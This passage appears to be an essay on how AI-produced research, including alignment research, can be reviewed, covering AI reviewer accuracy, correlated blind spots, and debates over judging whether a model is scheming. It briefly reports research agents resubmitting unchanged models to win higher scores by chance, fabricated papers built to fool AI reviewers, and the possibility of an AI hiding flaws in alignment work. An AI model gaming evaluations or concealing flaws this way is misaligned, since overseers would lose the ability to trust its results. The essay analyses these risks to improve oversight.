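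Reviewers also need to know what failed. If agents test 1,000 treatments that don't work, using a 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 50 will appear to work by chance. A reviewer who reads only those 50 reports may find each one convincing. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how many other attempts failed, but reviewers need that number to judge how well the model performs overall. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

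Reading selectively can save most of the review time when the chosen result comes with its own test, as a Lean proof does. It saves much less when the result, such as an overall judgement that a new AI model is safe to release, summarizes hundreds of experiments that nobody has read. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could lead to convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. They point out that alignment research includes many tasks without clear standards of success, where people find mistakes hard to recognize.

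### Whether intelligence or institutions hold research back

AI companies have proposed using AI to automate alignment research. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that structural barriers hold this research back more than a lack of intelligence does, and that useful progress depends on building up institutions. The paper challenges an ambitious form of the automation plan, which assumes that alignment research is limited mainly by how capable the available AI is, and so will speed up as models become more capable and more dangerous. On this assumption, some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

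The time it takes to train reviewers supports part of this argument. If the number of reviewers grows 25% a year, it rises by only 12% to 25% in 6 to 12 months. The great majority of the people judging research in the critical period would therefore have trained before it began. Organizations can remove some other barriers much faster, for example by moving staff or simplifying approvals.

More capable AI might also reduce the number of reviewers research needs. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) predicted that human time would stop being a constraint once models passed a certain threshold. Two others thought validation was the difficulty, because AI can easily generate ideas but has more trouble telling good ones from bad. If those two are right, AI will relieve the shortage of experts only if its judgement improves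 along with its output.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful about evaluation. He compares much of alignment research to biology, physics and computer science, where people have a decent record of judging results. Companies also want to automate those fields, so they have a commercial reason to solve the same evaluation problems. But he warns that mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and that the solutions could come too late for alignment if AI research speeds up before the rest of science.

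## AI systems as reviewers

If AI systems can review research as well as produce it, an organization can add reviewers as fast as its output grows. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes a test in which AI models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes on average to review a medical paper. After a hundredfold rise in output, the organization in the base case produces 200,000 papers a year and has enough experts to review 4% of them. Even at the slowest of those speeds, 19 copies of a model running all year could review every paper three times. Whether this would protect people who rely on the research depends on which errors the models find and whether several AI reviewers miss the same ones.

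### Matching human scores and finding errors

A common way to test an AI reviewer is to compare its scores with those of human referees. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) used 50 ICLR papers and found a correlation with the average human score of 0.62 for one model and about zero for another. Even a high correlation doesn't show that a model finds errors, since both the model and the referees could be giving higher scores to clear writing or fashionable topics. Human scores are also an unreliable standard. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, each rejected about half of those the other accepted.

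A better test is to plant errors in papers and count how many the reviewers find. In 2008, researchers gave 607 human reviewers three papers on clinical trials that contained deliberate flaws in method, such as faulty random assignment of patients. The reviewers found 27% of the flaws. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California has now given the same task to 15 AI models, Geekweek reports. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and the weakest found more than half. In a test using 58 trials published in 2026, the top result was 99%.

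The gap between people and models is probably smaller than it looks from these figures. Nobody had asked the human reviewers to list every error, so some may have stopped once they had a good reason to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison a little unfair because a model keeps looking. But people do miss a lot. Dudík cites a test at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw.

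Detection rates also don't count false alarms. The 45 scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* instead judged whether each of 2,960 individual criticisms was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
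| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human referee, but more of their correct criticisms were important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is statistically significant. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, and this limit may have helped them by excluding weaker points.

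About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct, so an AI reviewer adds useful criticisms to a human panel's. Replacing the panel would lose a lot, because the three models together commented on the same part of a paper as 83% of the human criticisms but made the same criticism only 46% of the time. They often lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of details across long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerated minor problems. These models are older than the best ones in the medical test, so the current gaps may be smaller.

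Novelty is harder to test than correctness. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a benchmark in which ten systems recognized copied or paraphrased claims more reliably than claims whose parts were scattered across several earlier papers. An expert who has followed a field for years is most useful for spotting the second kind.

### Feedback to authors before submission

An author can run an AI reviewer on a draft and fix the problems before anyone else sees it. This uses no referee time, and wrong criticisms do less harm than they would later, because the author knows the paper well enough to dismiss them. At the error rates in the table, slightly fewer than one in five AI criticisms would be wrong. Referees would benefit from cleaner papers, unless the same tools also led authors to submit more of them.

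Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University propose going further and replacing most refereeing with AI feedback, as Times Higher Education reports in *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. An author would generate an AI review with the journal's official prompt, then submit the paper with that review and a reply to it. The editor would decide based on these documents and perhaps a second AI review generated with a private prompt. Under the base-case assumptions about reviews, this would save 24 hours of referees' work per paper.

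King and Worthington base the proposal on 134 reviews that a Harvard service had paid experts to write. They generated an AI review to match each one and asked another model, GPT-5.5, to choose the better of each pair. It always chose the AI review. Three former journal editors who judged ten of the pairs preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

Ten pairs is a small sample, and the judges rated the reviews' quality, which isn't the same as checking whether each criticism was true. The political scientist Paul Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls the study provocative but overclaimed. He also describes the fear that a journal's official prompt would preserve whatever views dominated the field when someone wrote it.

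### Help for human referees

AI can also help referees write better reviews. In 2025, ICLR tried a tool that gave referees feedback on their reviews. In a randomized study of more than 20,000 reviews that Dudík cites, 27% of the referees who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and judges who didn't know which version they were reading found them more informative. In follow-up surveys and interviews by Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), referees valued the efficiency but worried about fairness and accountability. This kind of feedback makes reviews more thorough, but it probably takes referees more time, since they have to read it and revise.

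In 2026, ICML ran a randomized experiment on referees' use of AI. One policy banned AI entirely, while the other allowed referees to use it to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The organizers took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random tenth of them to the ban.

| | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
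| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Referees' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The policy made almost no difference to decisions or scores. A second comparison gave the same result across 940 papers that each had at least one referee randomly assigned to the ban and one to limited use. The difference in average score was 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

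Many referees ignored the rules, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of the policies than about the effects of AI-written reviews. In a later survey, 22.5% of referees under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted a forbidden use. AI-detection software classed 48% of reviews as human-written among referees randomly assigned to the ban, against 35% among those randomly assigned to limited use. If the policy changed who wrote the text in only 13% of reviews, and affected scores in no other way, an overall margin of 0.07 points corresponds to about half a point in those reviews. AI-written reviews could therefore still be noticeably harsher or kinder than human-written ones.

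Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson (2025), in *The AI Review Lottery*, did find that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance. The two results are compatible because this study looked at reviews that showed signs of AI assistance instead of comparing policies, and the models of that time were weaker.

Neither study shows that AI lets a conference manage with fewer referees. Referees at ICML who used AI reported saving time, but nobody measured their hours. The 22,977 AI reviews at AAAI-26 would have taken people about 184,000 hours at 8 hours each, but the conference used them in addition to human reviews. The pilot shows that a conference can produce AI reviews on that scale, but it doesn't show what would happen if they replaced human reviews.

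### Experts for the hard cases

An organization saves far more expert time if AI reviewers decide on the easy papers themselves and pass only the hard ones to people. The AI reviewers then need a reliable way to tell which papers are hard, just as a producer has to know when to ask a supervisor for help.

An AI reviewer's score can change when the same model reviews the same paper again. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that researchers at the University of Auckland tested this with nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers. Each model reviewed each paper ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers, while two other models did so for only about a third.

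Voss's conclusion that the models fail a basic requirement of review seems too harsh, because ten identical scores in a row is a strict standard. A model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time, independently on each run, would meet it for only 57% of papers. All ten scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. A one-point difference matters mainly for papers near the cut-off for acceptance, which an organization could send to a person. Repeating a human review ten times to find the doubtful cases would cost far too much.

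A consistent score can still be wrong. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. One gave an average score of 8.43 and rated 99% of the papers a weak accept or better, while another averaged 3.95 and rated 7% that highly. Correlations between pairs of models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, so the choice of model would strongly affect which papers reached an expert. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that scores also change between versions of a model, and recommends retesting any cut-off after an update.

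Specific errors are a better basis for dividing the work than scores, because a person can often confirm an error quickly once a reviewer has pointed it out. Suppose that 10% of the 200,000 papers contain a serious error, and that AI reviewers detect 96% of these but wrongly flag 10% of the sound papers. They would flag 19,200 faulty papers and 18,000 sound ones. Giving each flagged paper three full reviews would take almost 900,000 hours, more than four times the hours the experts have. Checking only the alleged error, at half an hour per paper, would take 18,600 hours.

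With errors of this kind, AI could be a practical way to restore most of the protection. The other 162,800 papers would still include 800, or about one in 200, with a serious error that no reviewer had noticed. An expert would have to check papers at random to find them, and sampling has limits when flaws are rare.

### Several layers of AI review

Some projects use AI reviewers at every stage and involve a person only at the end. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), AI agents reanalysed published finance papers under many assumptions. Separate agents audited each step, and a script checked each output before the paper moved to the next step. The first audit found errors that needed fixing in 49 papers. After the last audit, 108 serious findings in 69 papers remained unresolved, and 14 of those findings could change an estimate.

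A person with little time could start with those 14 findings instead of repeating every analysis. But the list contains only problems that at least one auditor noticed. The researchers also ran each paper just once, so they don't know how much the findings would change with other agents.

Layers work much better if reviewers can see how producers did the work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites a test in which AI auditors looked for hidden flaws in the methods of AI-produced research. They were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, barely better than chance, and 81.5% of the time when they also had the records of the work. People rarely have time to read such records, so AI reviewers offer scrutiny that most research has never had.

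Seeing a paper's records can also lead an internal reviewer to overrate how much other readers could verify. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the project's built-in AI reviewer could see the records of five AI-written papers and gave the papers 5.0 for verifiability. Two outside models that saw only the papers gave them average scores of 4.3 and 2.8. The internal reviewer was also a different model and read earlier drafts, so access to the records may explain only part of the gap.

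### When reviewers share a blind spot

Adding layers helps little if every layer misses the same flaws. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, the share of flaws that all three miss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Now suppose that 10% of flaws lie in a blind spot that the reviewers share, so none of them can find these. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, which means missing one in nine of the remaining flaws. Together, they miss

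0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%.

| AI reviewers | Flaws missed by all, independent errors | Flaws missed by all, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

After the second AI reviewer, more of the same kind catch almost no additional flaws. Adding a human who finds only half of all flaws, but doesn't share the AI reviewers' blind spot, would lower the share of flaws that every reviewer misses from 10.1% with three AI reviewers to about 5.1%.

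Comparing reviewers' findings won't reveal a blind spot they share. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many flaws two reviewers have missed, based on how many they both found. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, 100 of which neither reviewer can see, and each reviewer independently finds 800 of the other 900. About 711 flaws will be found by both, so the estimated total is 800 × 800 / 711, or 900, which omits the 100 flaws in the blind spot.

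Real AI reviewers fall somewhere between the two columns of the table. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper, each from a different reviewer. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two different AI models, compared with 3% of pairs from two humans. Part of that difference arises because the models' reviews were shorter. Even two identical lists of five separate criticisms would match in only 20% of pairs, and two identical lists of nine, about the average for a human review, would match in 11%. Still, 21% suggests that the models' short lists mostly contained the same criticisms.

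That study measured the criticisms reviewers made, but the calculation depends on the flaws they missed. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) comes closer, because it planted errors in 15 papers and recorded which systems found each one. Agreement between any two systems, corrected for chance, was at most 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. Several systems together should therefore catch more errors than one, but fewer than if they were independent. People can only plant kinds of errors they already know, so this test can't measure a blind spot that people and models share.

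Asking one model several times helps even less. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested this by having GPT-4o-mini rate the abstracts of 230 papers repeatedly. Averaging two ratings raised the correlation with the reference ranking from 0.40 to 0.46, and a third and fourth rating added nothing. At a fixed cut-off, the model's agreement with the true rejections stayed close to chance however many ratings the researchers averaged. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model and was given only abstracts, but the pattern matches what the calculation predicts for errors that recur in every run.

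Editors can also receive correlated reviews without knowing it. Giovanni Tripepi, an Italian epidemiologist, told TecnoAndroid (*Peer review e intelligenza artificiale*) that he and a colleague had received two identical reviews of one paper. He concluded that both referees had used the same AI. When he complained, the editor discarded the reviews and looked for new referees. An editor would find it much harder to notice two reviews from the same AI if their wording differed.

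In the old computing offices, two human computers working from the same faulty sheet could make the same error, and the offices solved this by using a different method of calculation. The equivalent for AI reviewers is to combine models from different companies with tests that rerun the code or collect new data.

### Papers written to pass AI review

Producers can learn what an AI reviewer rewards, which makes its blind spots more damaging. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* summarizes tests in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers designed to deceive them. Changing only a paper's style also changed their scores. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. These results come from experiments, and no conference accepted the fabricated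 papers.

Fast producers can get faulty work past a reviewer by trying repeatedly, without knowing what the reviewer rewards. If a faulty paper has a 4% chance of passing and an agent submits 50 slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%, provided each attempt is independent. Anthropic's research agents did something similar when they resubmitted unchanged models to try for a higher score by chance. An organization can reduce the risk by limiting attempts, recording failed ones and reserving one reviewer that producers never see.

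### Whether judging work is easier than doing it

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. A buyer can compare two phones without being able to build one, and a computer can check solutions to many mathematical problems much faster than it can find them. If the same is true of alignment research, AI can do most of the research while people focus on evaluating it.

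Leike's evidence from science is that a NeurIPS paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet two committees agree on 77% of decisions. The 2021 results imply that each committee accepted about 23% of papers, and two committees accepting that share at random would agree on about 65% of decisions. The reviewers therefore detected something real, but less than the 77% figure suggests. Two committees that agree on a paper could also both be wrong about it.

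An OpenAI experiment provides evidence that AI can help people evaluate work. People who saw a model's criticisms of a text found 50% more flaws than people who worked without them, although the task wasn't hard for humans and the model wasn't better at it than they were.

Leike also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether someone has forged it. Work by an author who wants to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. If a reviewer can't run code because it might be dangerous, writing new code might be easier than finding the hidden flaw. He proposes throwing away anything people can't evaluate rigorously, even though this loses some correct results.

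Some people doubt that anyone can evaluate alignment research. Leike replies that if no one could, research by humans would fail for the same reason. A person who found the solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked, so every developer would have to find it independently.

Carlsmith asks which parts of alignment research people can evaluate well enough. People do best when an experiment or a formal proof can settle the question. Einstein's theory of relativity took a conceptual leap, but other physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research that neither experiments nor proofs can test, since people have a poor record of judging philosophy and predictions about the distant future. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good at alignment research as the top human experts won't require major advances in such conceptual research.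 That AI could help with the harder questions.

A critic of this view can point out that people check a reported flaw more easily than they notice a missed one. An expert can investigate an AI reviewer's claim that an experiment measures the wrong thing, but if the AI reports no problem, the expert has nothing to investigate and can't tell a sound study from one whose flaw the AI missed. Other sciences have the same difficulty, so the commercial incentives Carlsmith counts on may help here too. They would help less if an AI deliberately hid flaws in alignment work while doing honest work elsewhere.

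### When sound studies support a wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues (May 2026) think the hardest task is deciding whether a new AI model is safe to use. They imagine each generation of AI agents helping to estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can't test this directly by giving a possibly dangerous model real power and seeing what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it proves.

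Suppose that ten studies all suggest a model isn't scheming, and that each result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent results would lower the probability of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, there remains a 10% chance that this theory is wrong, and the studies would then be worthless. The probability of scheming is

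0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%,

about 50 times as high. A reviewer could check each study and find no mistake in any of them. Adding more studies that use the same theory wouldn't bring the probability below 5%.

Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-produced research to be harder to check. Agents built on the same model have the same training, and they can produce so many studies that nobody can trace how the assumptions connect. Training also rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people overlook. Some will be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might put "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Later, the arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

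They accept that science often corrects its own errors, as physics did when it gave up the idea that light travels through a substance called the ether. But that correction took decades of experiments, and a wrong decision to release a dangerous model might leave no chance to correct it. This is also their strongest reply to Leike's point about human researchers, who in most fields can be wrong for a while without serious harm.

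Leike's rule of discarding what people can't evaluate would block some of these errors, but convincing mistakes would still pass. Another approach is to split a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, though some of the smaller judgements would still be difficult, and nobody has a good method for combining them when their uncertainties are correlated. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, designed to be as informative as possible, which people could check closely. A separate team could hide errors in a set of papers to test whether AI-assisted reviewers find them.

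None of the three positions assumes that AI reviewers can already be trusted to work alone. They differ mainly on how far people can rely on evaluation as AI takes over more of the research, and that affects which tasks people would keep.

### The work left for people

In Leike's view, people stop doing most of the research and spend their time judging it with AI help. He would also have people choose which problems to work on until they are confident that the models share their goals. Judging a large output is still a lot of work, but experts can start with a model's criticisms instead of reading each paper from the beginning.

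In Carlsmith's view, people remain responsible mainly for conceptual questions that no experiment or proof can settle. In other areas, AI research could continue while people examine the results and step in only when they find a problem. Review would then not slow the research, but a mistake could influence later work before anyone noticed it.

Bowkis and colleagues give people the largest role in the early stages. People would choose the goals, decide whether a measure of safety still reflects real safety, judge how far results apply outside the laboratory and combine the evidence into a verdict. As agents took over more of these tasks, people would become more like a funding body that reads reports and decides what to support. The danger is greatest then, because people would be judging finished assessments whose basis they hadn't examined.

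Journals have another reason to keep people involved, however many errors AI finds. Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* argues that authors can question human referees and sometimes persuade them, and that referees have a stake in whether a finding is true. An author can also argue with an AI reviewer and might change its verdict, but a person has to take responsibility if that verdict is wrong.
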